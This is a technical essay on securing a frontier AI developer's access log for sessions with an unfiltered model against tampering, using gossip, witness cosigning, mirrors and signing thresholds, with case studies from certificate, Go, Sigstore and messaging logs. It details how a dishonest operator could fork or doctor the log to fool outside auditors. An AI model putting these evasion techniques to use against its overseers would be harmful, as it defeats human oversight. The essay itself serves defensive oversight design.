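Hourly exchanges use about 20 megabytes a year, so data volume is no reason to exchange less often. A yearly exchange, perhaps as part of an annual audit, would still catch a fork that the operator maintained, and it might deter an employee who expected to still be at the company when the audit came. It offers little protection against a plot, because a model's entire period of internal use before release could fall between two exchanges.

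Exchanging heads every hour helps little if the checkers fetch new ones less often. If A and B fetch a new head once a month, a fork can go undetected for a month and an hour. The exchange also exposes an operator that freezes B's view, because A's head will be several days ahead of B's. To catch an operator that freezes all three checkers' views, they can require a newly dated head every hour, even when nobody has used the model.

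A long gap between exchanges also gives the developer time to hide the evidence. The gate stores the last head it accepted, as the Go programming language's download tool does, and this ties the gate to the true branch. After the executive's session, the developer could wipe the gate and restart it on the doctored branch, and by the time of a yearly exchange all four parties would agree. A gate can prevent this by sending out its head before opening each session, so that the evidence is already outside the building when the executive starts work. An hour might still be enough time to do serious harm, and the only complete answer is for the gate to wait until checkers have signed the head before opening the session.

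Nordberg and colleagues point out that some gossip connections don't confirm delivery, so an attacker can block them without the sender noticing. R, A and B can acknowledge every message and phone each other when an acknowledgment doesn't arrive. A root hash is only a few dozen characters long, so B can read it out to A. The call would reveal a conflict, but the two auditors would still need the signed heads to prove it to anyone else.

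### Auditors on the developer's premises

So far, A and B have compared heads from offices that the developer does not run. That may not be possible under the low-tech pathway in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where auditors work on corporate devices or in clean rooms. If A and B can send messages only through the developer's systems, the developer could replace A's "four entries, root 21" with "four entries, root 74", and B would receive it with a valid signature from the developer. A and B can't prevent this by signing their messages if they keep their keys on the developer's laptops.

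The developer may be able to deceive B without a fork. If B reads the log on a company computer, the computer can display the harmless version of entry 2 and report that the entries match root 21. The operator has signed only one log, and R, A, B and the gate all hold the same heads, so gossip finds nothing. The theorems of Dowling and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume that an honest checker does its own hashing.

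B therefore needs to hash the entries on a machine the developer hasn't touched and take the head home. No entries have to leave the building. B can bring a laptop, load the entries, compute the root and leave the laptop in a locked room on site. The head fits on a sheet of paper and discloses little beyond the date and the number of entries. A developer might consider even that number sensitive, but it would already be giving the regulator similar totals under the reporting that Delaney and colleagues propose.

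If the developer refuses both requests, only R can still check the log from outside, and if R is captured, nobody can. The right to bring in a machine and carry out a head therefore matters more to an auditor than most other terms of access.

On-site auditors also tend to visit only occasionally, and one who collects heads only on a quarterly visit could miss a fork for three months. The developer can avoid that by sending heads to the auditors' own offices every hour and keeping the entries on site. At the next visit, B loads the entries onto the laptop and checks that they hash to the newest head received at the office. If consistency proofs connect that head to the ones before it, this single check covers every hour since the last visit.

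## Witness cosigning: outside signatures before a head is accepted

With witness cosigning, the gate opens the executive's session only after enough witnesses have checked the newest head and added their own signatures, called cosignatures. Under gossip, the gate opens the session before the checkers compare heads.

Cosigning helps most when the developer controls the gate's network connection. The developer could delay detection by gossip if it blocked the gate's heads from reaching the checkers, but blocking cosignatures only keeps its own gate shut. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas et al., 2015) addresses such a situation, in which an attacker has stolen an authority's signing key and controls all of the victim's internet access. The victim can still check the cosignatures because they arrive with the statement they cover.

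### The executive's session, step by step

C2SP, a community project that publishes cryptographic specifications, gives exact rules in its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. Suppose R, A and B are all witnesses and the gate requires a cosignature from each. The log has only entry 1, so its root is that entry's hash, 17, and all three have signed that head. The executive now asks for a session with the unfiltered model.

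The operator writes entry 2, which hashes to 42, and signs the head "two entries, root 46". It sends B the old size (1), the consistency proof (here the single number 42) and the new head. B's software then takes these steps:

1. It checks the developer's signature on the head, using the public key B already has for this log.
2. It checks that the old size matches the last head B cosigned. If not, it refuses and replies with the size B did sign, so that the operator can prepare the right proof.
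3. It checks the proof by combining 17 with 42 to get 46.
4. It stores the new head in place of the old one.
5. It signs the head together with the current time and returns the cosignature.

R and A do the same. The operator attaches the three cosignatures to the head and sends it to the gate with an inclusion proof for entry 2. The gate makes its usual checks and then checks the cosignatures against its own list of witnesses' public keys. It ignores signatures from any other key, so the developer gains nothing by inventing witnesses. All three cosignatures are valid, and the session opens.

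B's software has to compare sizes and store the new head as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, the operator could send a two-entry head and a three-entry head at the same time. The software might check both against the one-entry head, store the three-entry head, and then overwrite it with the two-entry head. B would have signed for entry 3 but kept no record of it, and the operator could get B to sign a different entry 3.

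Suppose the developer wants B to see the harmless record in place of the executive's session. The operator has several ways to try.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Open the session without asking B | The gate lacks B's cosignature and stays shut |
| Send B the doctored two-entry head, root 97, after the session | B already has root 46 for two entries and refuses |
| Send B a doctored three-entry head, root 98, after the session | With a real hash function, no proof connects root 46 to root 98, so B refuses |
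| Send B the doctored head before the session and the true one afterwards | B signs root 97 and then refuses root 46, so the gate stays shut |
| Get B's signature on the true head, then give B the harmless record to read | The entries hash to 97, but B signed 46 |

The protocol allows a witness to keep a refused request, since it may prove a fork. Gossip among R, A and B missed the planned fork, but the fork fails here because the gate requires their signatures on the true log.

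The executive still gets the session because B signed the head without reading entry 2. The developer can no longer hide entry 2 by giving B a different log, but B may not read the entry until the next audit.

### The gate's list of witnesses

The developer could get around this by replacing B's public key in the gate's list with one of its own. Syta and colleagues assume that a list of witnesses changes slowly and that everyone who relies on it already has the right keys. The developer's engineers maintain the gate, so the list needs some protection for that assumption to hold here.

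*Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes a USB security device that could enforce witness cosigning. The device signs a message only after verifying proof that the message is in a log with the required cosignatures. It derives its signing key partly from the list of witnesses and the rule for counting them, so changing the list also changes the key. Möller built it for older systems that check signatures but don't support logs.

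A gate could work the same way if the servers running the model accepted only sessions signed with the original key. A developer that removed B from the list would then get a different key, and the servers would reject its sessions. Signing takes about 15 seconds, which is short enough for an executive to wait. But the developer also runs those servers, so the checkers would have to inspect the servers' settings as well as the gate's.

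### CoSi and its thousands of witnesses

Syta and colleagues argue that, to deceive someone who demands W cosignatures, an attacker must either obtain the secret keys of the authority and W witnesses or submit the false statement to at least one honest witness and risk exposure. They consider obtaining the keys implausible if the witnesses are numerous and diverse, but an access log with three checkers can only have diverse witnesses, not numerous ones.

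Syta and colleagues claim that a client who demands f + 1 cosignatures is protected from secret statements if the attacker controls at most f witnesses, because at least one honest witness must have seen the statement. A dishonest authority could still create a split view by sending one history to some honest witnesses and a second history to others, since each group would sign a consistent log. In a footnote, they give a stricter rule that prevents this. If at most f of 3f + 1 witnesses are dishonest, the client must demand 2f + 1 signatures, which means three out of four to tolerate one dishonest witness.

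Collecting separate signatures is simple, but checking them becomes slow as the number of witnesses grows. Syta and colleagues designed CoSi, a protocol that combines the signatures into one. Each witness has a secret number x and publishes X = Gˣ, where G is a public value and nobody knows a practical way to recover x from X. To sign a statement S, each witness picks a fresh random number v and sends Gᵛ. A leader multiplies these values to get V, then hashes V with S to get a number c. Each witness replies with v − cx, and the leader adds the replies to get r. The signature is the pair c and r.

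To check the signature, anyone can multiply the witnesses' public keys into a single key K and compute Gʳ × Kᶜ. The secret numbers cancel out and leave V, which must give c when hashed with S. The witnesses pass their numbers up a branching tree, so nobody has to communicate with everyone. The signature records which witnesses were missing and takes up less than 100 bytes when nearly all of them took part.

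Combining witnesses' signatures into one creates a risk that separate signatures don't have. A dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's key, then produce combined signatures that seem to include that witness. Syta and colleagues therefore require every witness to prove that it knows the private key for its public key.

"Keeping Authorities 'Honest or Bust' with Decentralized Witness Cosigning" reports tests of CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, with a 200-millisecond round trip between any two witnesses. A signing round with 8,192 witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Separate signatures were faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to Google's log software for web certificates required changing about 315 lines and took one person less than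 a week.

R, A and B can send three separate signatures, and the measurements show that even a very large group adds only seconds. Syta and colleagues acknowledge that this delay makes cosigning a poor fit for statements that an authority must sign in great numbers or instantly, but an access log has few entries. They also say that a witness group can't be open to everyone, because an attacker could fill it with false members, so they recommend gossip as a complement, since anyone can take part in it.

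### Witnesses that never talk to one another

CoSi's witnesses have to cooperate on each signature. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) removes that requirement. In its protocol, the operator broadcasts each new head, and each online witness checks a consistency proof and stores the head. A client later asks the witnesses for signed copies of their recent heads and accepts a head that enough of them have signed.

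Honest witnesses can prevent a split view without communicating with each other because any two large enough groups of signers overlap. Suppose there are four witnesses, one of them dishonest, and clients demand three signatures. If the operator obtained three signatures on each of two heads, it would have six signatures from four witnesses, so at least two witnesses signed both heads. At least one of those two is honest, and an honest witness signs a second head only if it extends the first.

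Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the general case for N = VF + 1 witnesses, of whom F are dishonest and V sets the size of the group relative to F. The client must require (V + 1)F/2 + 1 signatures. When V is 3, this matches the 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 in Syta and colleagues' footnote. A client that requires every witness's signature, as the gate does here, is safe as long as one witness is honest.

They then prove that the operator can't split the view between a client and an auditor with a full copy of the log, provided both use the same witnesses. Here the client is the developer's gate and the auditor is B. The shared witnesses are essential. In a 2022 message to the mailing list of Sigsum, a log for software signatures, Niels Möller pointed out that an operator could show entirely different logs to two groups of witnesses that share no members, and nobody would notice. If the gate counted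 only R's and A's signatures, the operator could keep showing B the doctored log.

Möller suggested keeping witnesses anonymous until the operator has committed to a head, which would make such a split harder because the operator couldn't choose which version to send. In the C2SP protocol, the operator instead contacts each witness directly. Its advantage is that the gate receives the head and all the cosignatures from the operator and can check them offline, while Meiklejohn and colleagues' client has to contact the witnesses itself.

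Requiring signatures can delay or block a new head when witnesses are unreliable. With four witnesses and three signatures required, a dishonest witness can refuse to answer, so the other three must all be online. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider perfect uptime unrealistic, and they simulated three less demanding combinations with a 100-millisecond delay on every message. In two of them, a new head reached enough witnesses in 0.3 and 0.48 seconds. The third took about three seconds because a quarter of its few witnesses were dishonest, the honest ones could be offline a tenth of the time, and the operator had to repeat its requests. The developer's gate requires every signature, so a single outage at B's office would stop all privileged work. The developer will ask for a rule that tolerates one outage.

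### What a cosignature attests

Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, B's signature on "two entries, root 46" means this was the largest consistent head B had seen for the developer's log at the stated time. B vouches for the log's name, size and root, but not for any extra lines of text in the head. A developer could write "all sessions approved" on such a line and collect three genuine signatures under it. C2SP's specification for heads, *tlog checkpoint*, recommends leaving these lines out because auditors can't check them.

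B hasn't read or judged the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware (the software built into devices) whose witnesses can't tell whether an entry is legitimate. In the access log, an improper session with an unfiltered model gets the same three cosignatures as a routine safety test. A legislator who hears that three outside parties signed the log before each session could easily mistake their signatures for approval.

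Syta and colleagues suggest collecting two signatures when a check might take too long. A witness gives the first at once, to attest that it has seen the statement, and the second only if it finishes checking in time. C2SP's rules allow this, because a signer may attach additional promises to a key if it announces them in advance and each key always carries the same ones. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft design for web certificates, also defines cosigners as services that may attest to more than a log's correct operation. B could use one key for the gate's cosignatures, the only signatures the gate would wait for, and a second key to attest that it has read every entry up to a given head and found an approval for each session.

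An operator can freeze an auditor's view by sending only old heads, and the time on a cosignature helps the auditor notice. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a set of design notes, describes such a freeze in a log whose heads are all properly cosigned. Neither the operator nor any witness has signed anything false, so there is no misconduct to prove afterwards. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves open how auditors should get current heads. B avoids this problem as long as the gate requires B's own signature, because the last head B signed shows how many entries B should have received.

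### First signatures and lost memory

When a witness first signs for a log, it has no earlier head to compare. The protocol treats its previous size as zero and requires an empty proof, so the witness signs any head that the operator has validly signed. The documentation for *Witness* calls this trust on first use. Möller pointed out in his 2022 message that anyone who sees a single cosignature must therefore assume it could be the witness's first, which shows nothing about the log's past. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that every entry in the smaller log is still in the larger one.

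A new auditor can be tricked into signing a rewritten log. Suppose B joins when the log already has four entries. If R and A are captured and the developer has reset the gate, the operator can rewrite entry 2 the night before, and B will sign root 74 in good faith. To prevent this, B can collect old cosigned heads from R, A and the previous auditor before signing anything, and demand a consistency proof from each old head to the current one. One honest source is enough to expose the rewrite. When the log is new, R, A and B can read out the root of its first head to one another before they sign it.

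A witness that loses its stored heads is in the same position as a new one, except that the gate already trusts its key. Restoring an old backup, the mistake that forked Venafi's log in 2017, is almost as bad. Suppose B has cosigned the true two-entry head, root 46, and then restores a backup from the day before, when the log had one entry and its root was 17. The operator sends the doctored head, root 97, with 35 as proof. Combining 17 with 35 gives 97, so B cosigns the doctored head too.

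B has now signed two conflicting heads. Outsiders can't tell whether B made a mistake or took a bribe, and someone who broke into B's computer could deliberately cause the same result. So after any loss of data, B should retire its key, ask R and A for the latest head, and have the gate's list updated with a new key. Replacing the key is inconvenient, but everyone involved will know that it happened.

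### Dedicated witness hardware

A tool from Möller's work with the TKey enforces this rule for log operators. The device stores the last head it signed and requires a consistency proof before signing another, so a hacker who controls the computer it is plugged into can't make it sign a fork. The signing key depends on a random number in the same storage, so wiping the device changes the key. Someone who can physically copy the storage chip and later restore the old contents can still defeat this protection. Signing takes about 0.7 seconds.

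As of October 2025, Möller had not built a version for witnesses, which would have to remember a head for each log they follow. R, A and B follow only one log, so they need little more than the existing tool.

The ArmoredWitness is a small open-source computer that custodians can plug in to run a witness. TrustFabric developed it after running a network of volunteers who used ordinary software, and having trouble updating the software and the list of logs consistently. The device verifies its own software each time it starts, and TrustFabric records every firmware release in a public log so that outsiders can rebuild the firmware and check that it matches. According to transparency.dev, fifteen custodians have one.

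Those fifteen devices all rely on TrustFabric's reputation, according to transparency.dev, so they don't amount to fifteen independent witnesses. The documentation for *Witness* shows a head from a log of software for Google's Pixel phones with cosignatures from two ArmoredWitness devices, both of which depend on that same team.

The same problem would arise if the developer supplied R, A and B with identical signing devices. The gate would count three cosignatures even if the developer's firmware could produce all of them. Each checker needs to choose its own device and control its updates, and the devices should preferably come from different suppliers.

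### A witness and a mirror

A witness may sign a head without receiving the entries it covers. The operator could get B's cosignature for the executive's session and then refuse to show B entry 2. B would know an entry was missing but not what it contained, and by then the session would be over.

Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Mirrors*, a mirror keeps a full copy of the log and signs a head only after it has saved all the entries and made them accessible. The operator first sends the head and a consistency proof, as it would to a witness, then uploads the new entries in packages of up to 256, each with a proof that they belong to that head. An organization may run both a witness and a mirror, but it must use separate names for them so that relying parties know which promise they are getting.

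If the gate requires a signature from B's mirror, it stays shut until the developer hands over entry 2, so the executive can't start work before then. Without an agreed policy on deletion, the mirror must also keep its whole copy, which survives if the developer destroys the original. The mirror's signature doesn't show that anyone has read the entries or that they are true. If the operator falsely recorded the session as a safety test, B's mirror would still store the entry and sign.

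C2SP's mirrors publish their copies, but an access log can't be made public. B would need a private mirror, open only to people entitled to read the entries. It could run on the machine that B already keeps in a locked room at the developer's premises. The developer could disconnect the machine but couldn't forge its signatures while the key stayed inside. However, the developer would have long periods alone with the machine, so B would have to seal its storage against copying and restoring.

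The gate could require a mirror's signature from only one of the three checkers and ordinary cosignatures from the other two, which would leave only one extra copy of the entries to protect. If the checker with the mirror were captured, the developer could again withhold entries from the other two.

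## How many independent checkers the existing logs have

In theory, gossip and cosigning both work with only a few checkers. Premise 1 is also based on the belief that, in practice, the logs people already trust have many independent checkers. The table covers four kinds of log as they stood in 2026.

| Log | Relying party and what it checks | Outside checkers | Outside signatures on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
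| Web certificates | The browser checks signed promises, usually from two logs | 13 organizations that run monitors, plus Chrome's spot checks | None |
| Go modules | The go command checks an inclusion proof and consistency with the last head it saw | Source Spotter, and anyone else who runs an auditor | None required |
| Signed software (Sigstore) | Signature-checking software looks for evidence that the log holds the signature | Any software maintainer who runs a monitor | None built into the default log |
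| Messaging keys | The app checks that a contact's key is in the log | Cloudflare for WhatsApp; Cloudflare and Trail of Bits for Signal | One auditor for WhatsApp, two for Signal |

### Thirteen monitors for the web

*CTng*, a 2026 design by Kong, James and colleagues for a successor to Certificate Transparency, counts six log operators, including Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, and 13 organizations that run monitors. Browsers usually require two logs to promise to record a certificate. The browser maker approves the list of logs, but the company issuing the certificate chooses among them, so a dishonest one can pick logs that will cooperate with it.

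Kong and colleagues write that the deployed system has no mechanism to verify that a log shows everyone the same tree, and that nobody has standardized or deployed gossip. They are right about formal mechanisms, but a few volunteers on a public mailing list did expose the forks at Izenpe, Venafi and TrustAsia. Browsers don't wait for these volunteers' findings before accepting a certificate.

Their remedy would make the monitors' work compulsory. Monitors would compare what each log had shown them and jointly sign the result, and browsers would rely on the joint signature. The design requires a majority of the monitors to be honest. Kong and colleagues report that it can support 32 monitors, about two and a half times the number of organizations that run one today.

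### Chrome's spot checks

Browsers could act as checkers too, and Chrome tests a small share of the promises it receives against Google's records of the logs. It asks about a group of certificates at once, so Google can't tell which one the user came across.

In March 2025 these checks exposed logs that were missing their publication deadlines. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) dates the first trouble to March 3, when a surge of new certificates slowed three of the company's logs. Google emailed DigiCert about missed deadlines on March 17. On March 27, Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team wrote that Chrome was regularly receiving reports of violations from its spot checks on two of the logs, and asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates in them. Some entries in the third log's database never reached its tree, even after several days. DigiCert's own alarms had been going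 off, but the staff responsible for them weren't familiar with the log software. The company gave up all three logs.

Those logs had published late, which is not a split view, but the same test would catch some forks. If an operator put a fraudulent certificate only on a branch shown to one victim, Google's copy of the log would lack the certificate, and a browser that happened to check would report it. The chance of detection rises with the number of people the operator deceives. If Chrome tested one promise in a thousand, it would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching a certificate that browsers accepted once, and a 63 percent chance if they accepted it a thousand times.

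Sampling would therefore be nearly useless for the developer's access log, where the operator may want to hide a single session. The gate handles few enough sessions that it can report every head.

Chrome's users also don't count as millions of independent checkers, because Google writes the browser, keeps the records and receives the reports. Anyone who gained control of Google could disable the whole check.

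### The missing files in Cloudflare's log

A monitor can also run without anyone paying attention to it. In July 2025 Cloudflare launched a family of web-certificate logs called Raio and asked Chrome and Apple to accept them. These logs publish their hashes and entries as small files called tiles. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) gives a timeline of what happened next.

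At 10:24 UTC on July 30, about 18 hours after the application, two brief storage failures triggered a bug that left one of the logs running with some of its tiles missing. Cloudflare's monitor recorded an error 47 minutes later but raised no alarm. The Chrome team told Cloudflare about the fault almost 27 hours after it happened. When Valenta credited Chrome with the discovery, DeBlasio replied that all the credit belonged to Andrew Ayer.

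Three weeks later Ayer also found that some of Raio's entries had incomplete certificate chains. Each entry's chain should lead back to an issuer that the log accepts. Cloudflare's first repair left new entries pointing to files that didn't exist, which stopped Ayer's monitor from reading the logs, and he reported that too. Cloudflare then rewrote entries it had already published, with the agreement of Ayer and the Chrome team. It could do this without creating a fork because the tree's hashes don't cover the chain.

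An access log should hash every field. If the hash left out the approver's name, the developer could change the name after the executive's session, and every root, proof and cosignature would still be valid.

The figure of 13 organizations therefore overstates how closely the logs are watched. One person outside Cloudflare found both of Raio's faults, and in 2017 Google's two monitors missed the bad head that Venafi's log had signed.

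### One server and one outside auditor for Go

The Go programming language has a public log of fingerprints for modules, which are packages of shared code. Programmers download modules with the go command, which won't install a public version whose fingerprint isn't in the log. Cox and Valsorda (2019), who designed the system, also had the command save the latest head it has received and check every later head against it. If two heads conflict, the command prints a prominent warning and stops the build.

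The saved head survives the command that clears other downloaded data, so it disappears only if somebody deletes it by hand. An access gate's saved head needs the same protection against routine cleaning.

Google runs the only server for Go's checksum database. Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organizations vouch for each module separately, with the go command accepting a majority. They preferred a single log that would preserve evidence of an attack, because an attacker could compromise two of the three organizations, or three of the five, without anyone detecting it.

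Cox and Valsorda's case for a single log depends on the log having many users, because an attacker would have to keep a victim permanently separated from the rest. Programmers can also reach the log through proxies, which are servers run by other organizations, so the attacker would have to compromise every proxy the victim might use. They argue that adding more log servers would therefore help little. This reasoning doesn't apply to the developer's single gate, because the operator can always recognize it.

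Cox and Valsorda hoped that the organizations running proxies would audit the log as well. Ayer, the auditor with the longest public record, came from outside that group. His Source Spotter has checked since 2020 that Google's log stays consistent and never lists two fingerprints for one version. He gives his reasons in his post *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (agwa.name, 2025). Google's own published checks don't help anyone who is worried about Google.

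Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* showed on February 15, 2026, that the service had verified a head covering 50,138,204 entries and had no backlog. It listed no inconsistent heads. Programmers can also upload the head saved by their own go command. The service reports whether the head is consistent, inconsistent or still pending, and publishes any inconsistent head as evidence.

This is gossip, but users have to type a command to take part. The empty list shows that no fork has reached Source Spotter, but it is little evidence against a fork aimed at a programmer who has never uploaded a head.

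Under the design by Cox and Valsorda, all Go users get the same source code for a given version unless Google forks the log. A fork leaves proof, but somebody has to find it. This is weaker than Valsorda's claim in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* that the log guarantees every Go user in the world the same code. Ayer warns that Go's safeguards "mean nothing if no one is checking".

According to agwa.name, Go's version selection gives a module's owner time to respond to a detected attack before most users have installed the malicious release. The access gate doesn't provide this delay.

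Ayer also noticed a way that Google could deceive him alone. Source Spotter rebuilds Go's own tools from source code and compares the results with the fingerprints in the log. By October 2025 it had matched 2,672 of them. The source files it downloaded weren't in the log, so Google could have published tools with a backdoor, a hidden way into any computer that runs them, and sent source code with the same backdoor only to Source Spotter. The rebuilt tools would have matched. Ayer now publishes a fingerprint of every source file he uses, so that others can compare it with theirs.

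The developer could use the same trick on an access log's auditors with the documents behind an entry, for example by showing B a forged approval for the executive's session and showing R and A something else. If all three checkers hash each document they receive and exchange the hashes, they will find the difference without sharing the documents themselves.

### Sigstore's postponed witnesses

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, records signatures in a log called Rekor. A signed package is stored with evidence that Rekor holds its signature, and software that checks the package also checks that evidence.

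Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a rebuilt version of the log and promised to build witnessing into it soon. The first public instance dates from October 2025. The new version takes a few seconds to respond because it processes entries in batches, but Sigstore considered the stronger guarantees worth the wait. It planned to move everyone to v2 and eventually stop accepting entries in v1.

Sigstore changed its plan in 2026 and now says that its public service will keep v1 as the default for the foreseeable future. Moving to v2 would break some existing software, as will the coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography, and the project wants to disrupt its users as little as possible. Projects that manage their own signing can still choose v2, but people who use the default won't get any witnessing that v2 offers.

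The obstacle here is upgrading everyone's software. An access log doesn't have this problem because its only relying party is the gate, so its designers can require cosignatures from the first day.

Software maintainers do most of the outside checking of Rekor. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* describes the security firm Trail of Bits' 2025 work on rekor-monitor, a program that warns maintainers when somebody signs with their identity and checks that old log entries haven't changed. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it. A hosted service that would alert subscribers is still only a proposal.

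Thousands of maintainers could run the program, each mainly to look for their own name. That helps against a thief, but a monitor that compares the log only with its own earlier copy is in B's position and won't notice a fork.

An access log could send similar alerts, notifying the engineer of entry 4 of every session opened in their name. The engineer would then find out if a colleague had used their account. The alerts would not help catch the executive, who knows about the session and wants to hide it.

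### Messaging keys, the nearest precedent

Messaging apps come closest to the developer's situation, because only one or two outside organizations sign their logs of users' keys, and those organizations can't see the contents. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt each message with the recipient's public key, which they fetch from the company's server. A dishonest server could hand out its own key and read the messages. Key transparency puts the keys in a log, and each user's app checks that the log shows the right key for that user.

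Until recently these logs had weak defenses against split views. *Consistency-or-Die* (Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, 2024) examined three services and found none satisfactory. Apple's iMessage relied on gossip between users, who had no good independent channel for it. Zoom planned to appoint outside auditors but had not yet done so. WhatsApp kept its records in an online storage service with a five-year retention rule, so users had to trust the storage company.

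Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's log since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* (2026). Cloudflare describes its job as guaranteeing that every epoch, WhatsApp's term for a version of its tree, is valid and globally unique. Global uniqueness rules out a split view. Cloudflare sees only hashes of the contact details. The companies call it an auditor, but it does the work of a witness, and the users' apps read the entries.

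Two such auditors, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, sign Signal's log. Softprom's *Cloudflare Becomes Signal Key Transparency Auditor 2026* (2026) reports that Cloudflare announced its role on August 11, 2026. The Next Web raises the concern that Cloudflare now audits both apps, but concludes that Signal's design would survive a dishonest Cloudflare because Signal has a second auditor. That is true only if Signal's app requires both signatures. If it accepted either one alone, Signal could get a dishonest Cloudflare to sign a false branch and ask Trail of Bits to sign the true one.

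According to the IETF's draft standard *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), users who depend on one outside auditor must trust it not to collude with the log and sign a fork. A log can reduce that risk by using several auditors. The draft then requires valid signatures from at least a majority, so that separate groups can't approve different versions. With two auditors, both must sign. The detailed rules, in *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), are also still a draft.

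McMillion expects auditors to work in the background, so their signatures may be older than the newest head. Apps reject signatures older than a limit set in the log's settings. For messaging, a short lag is reasonable because it keeps the service fast. The developer's gate allows no lag because it waits for B's signature.

The draft also lets a new auditor start partway through a log without processing its whole history, and it gives users each auditor's starting point. The developer's gate should store the starting point of any auditor who replaces B.

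Under McMillion's draft, users who don't trust the auditor can compare heads with each other, or contact the log anonymously and see whether it returns the same head as when they log in. An operator that shows users different branches will probably send the wrong one eventually if it doesn't know who is asking.

Anonymous requests would not expose the planned fork, in which R, A and B all hold the doctored log, because the operator can recognize the gate's requests and answer all others with the doctored head.

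Brorsson and colleagues consider even the committees of 10 to 50 outside members in earlier proposals highly inadequate for services such as WhatsApp, because a powerful attacker could corrupt a fixed group of that size. They would replace these committees with users chosen secretly at random. By this standard, WhatsApp's one auditor, Signal's two and the developer's three checkers are far too few.

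The committees they criticize need about two-thirds of their members to be honest, whereas a gate that requires every signature needs only one honest checker. But an attacker still needs to corrupt only R, A and B, and knows who they are.

### Audit logs for AI systems

Recent designs for AI audit logs make outside checkers optional. In the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues, the organization keeps the ledger itself, in a single file. Each record includes a hash of its own contents combined with the previous record's hash, so a change to an old record breaks every link after it. An auditor verifies the file by recalculating the hashes from the beginning.

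This check misses a replaced entry if the operator recalculates the rest of the chain. With the toy hash function, the chain starts from a fixed value of 10 and combines each result with the next entry's hash. The four entries, 17, 42, 58 and 93, produce the chain 50, 45, 42, 78. If the operator swaps the executive's session for the harmless record, 35, and recalculates the rest, the chain becomes 50, 96, 95, 37. Both versions pass the auditor's check. B could tell them apart only with an earlier record of the original chain values 45, 42 or 78.

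Ojewale and colleagues say a stronger system could add signatures or anchor the file to an outside timestamping or transparency service. The prototype relies on hashes alone, so an auditor who obtained both chains couldn't prove that the operator had written them, whereas a forked tree head carries the operator's signature.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, presents RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that applies a policy to each request made to an AI system, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. It then groups the records into Merkle trees and signs each root together with a link to the previous root. An auditor who has independently obtained the public key can verify that a receipt's record is in the log.

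Beshane acknowledges that the signer can still leave out records not yet in a signed tree, or show different histories to different people, unless clients compare heads or an outside witness takes part. The prototype has no gossip or witnesses. It also doesn't cover an operator that restores an older, valid copy of the whole log, a rollback that saved heads would expose.

The experiments concern a different fault that can also affect an access log. If the gate opens a session without waiting for its log entry to reach permanent storage, a power failure before the entry is stored leaves the session unrecorded. On the one Apple computer that Beshane tested, waiting for storage raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. That slowdown would be severe for a popular chatbot but negligible for a log with a thousand sessions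 a day.

Of the related designs Beshane cites, SIGIL comes closest to having outside checkers. It keeps a blockchain registry of audits of the add-on skills that AI agents load, and outside parties also hold copies of the registry. However, it does not record who has used a model.

### Few checkers, but an open door

None of these systems has many independent checkers. The largest count of active organizations is 13, and several of the same people and companies are involved in more than one system. Ayer found the faults in Raio and also audits Go's log. Cloudflare operates web-certificate logs, runs its own monitor and audits both messaging apps. Google makes Chrome, operates certificate logs and runs Go's only server. Trail of Bits signs Signal's log and helped build Sigstore's monitor. Anyone who gained control of Google and Cloudflare would weaken the checks on three of the four kinds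 of log in the table.

The record also doesn't show that a few checkers are enough. They have caught late entries, missing files and accidental forks by operators who weren't trying to hide them. No operator is known to have forked one of these logs on purpose, though a careful, dishonest one might have done so without anyone finding out.

Web-certificate logs, Go's log and Sigstore's do have an advantage over the access log, because anyone may start checking them without permission. Ayer didn't need Google's consent to audit its log, and if he stopped, somebody else could take over. An operator who wants to fork a public log can't know everyone who might notice, but the developer can, because its contracts and the law will name R, A and B, and nobody else may read the entries.

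## How many captured checkers each signing rule survives

The developer knows R, A and B by name, so it can work out how many of them it would have to capture, which depends on how many cosignatures the gate requires. Under a k-of-n rule, the gate accepts a head only if at least k of n named witnesses have cosigned it. So far the gate has used a 3-of-3 rule. The developer would prefer 2-of-3, which tolerates one outage.

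Let f be the number of captured witnesses. An honest witness signs a head only if it extends the last one it signed. A captured witness either signs whatever the operator sends, including conflicting heads, or refuses to sign anything, whichever does more harm.

### Split views, unseen heads and stalls

A signing rule can allow a split view. To get both branches accepted, the operator divides the n − f honest witnesses into two groups, as equal as possible, and shows each group a different branch. Every honest witness signs the branch it sees, and the captured witnesses sign both. The branch with fewer signatures then has f + ⌊(n − f)/2⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. Both branches pass if that number reaches k, so the rule prevents a split view only when

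k > f + ⌊(n − f)/2⌋

Möller (2023) derived this condition in a post to the Sigsum mailing list, but said only that this seemed to be the attacker's best strategy. Meiklejohn and colleagues' proof that large enough groups of signers must overlap confirms the condition, because their threshold is the same in these terms. More simply, a rule prevents a split view as long as no more than 2k − n − 1 checkers are captured.

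A k-of-n rule can also accept a head that no honest checker has seen. This can happen once the number of captured checkers, f, reaches k, because they can supply all the required signatures themselves. Syta and colleagues therefore set the threshold at f + 1 signatures, which means a k-of-n rule prevents this with up to k − 1 captured checkers.

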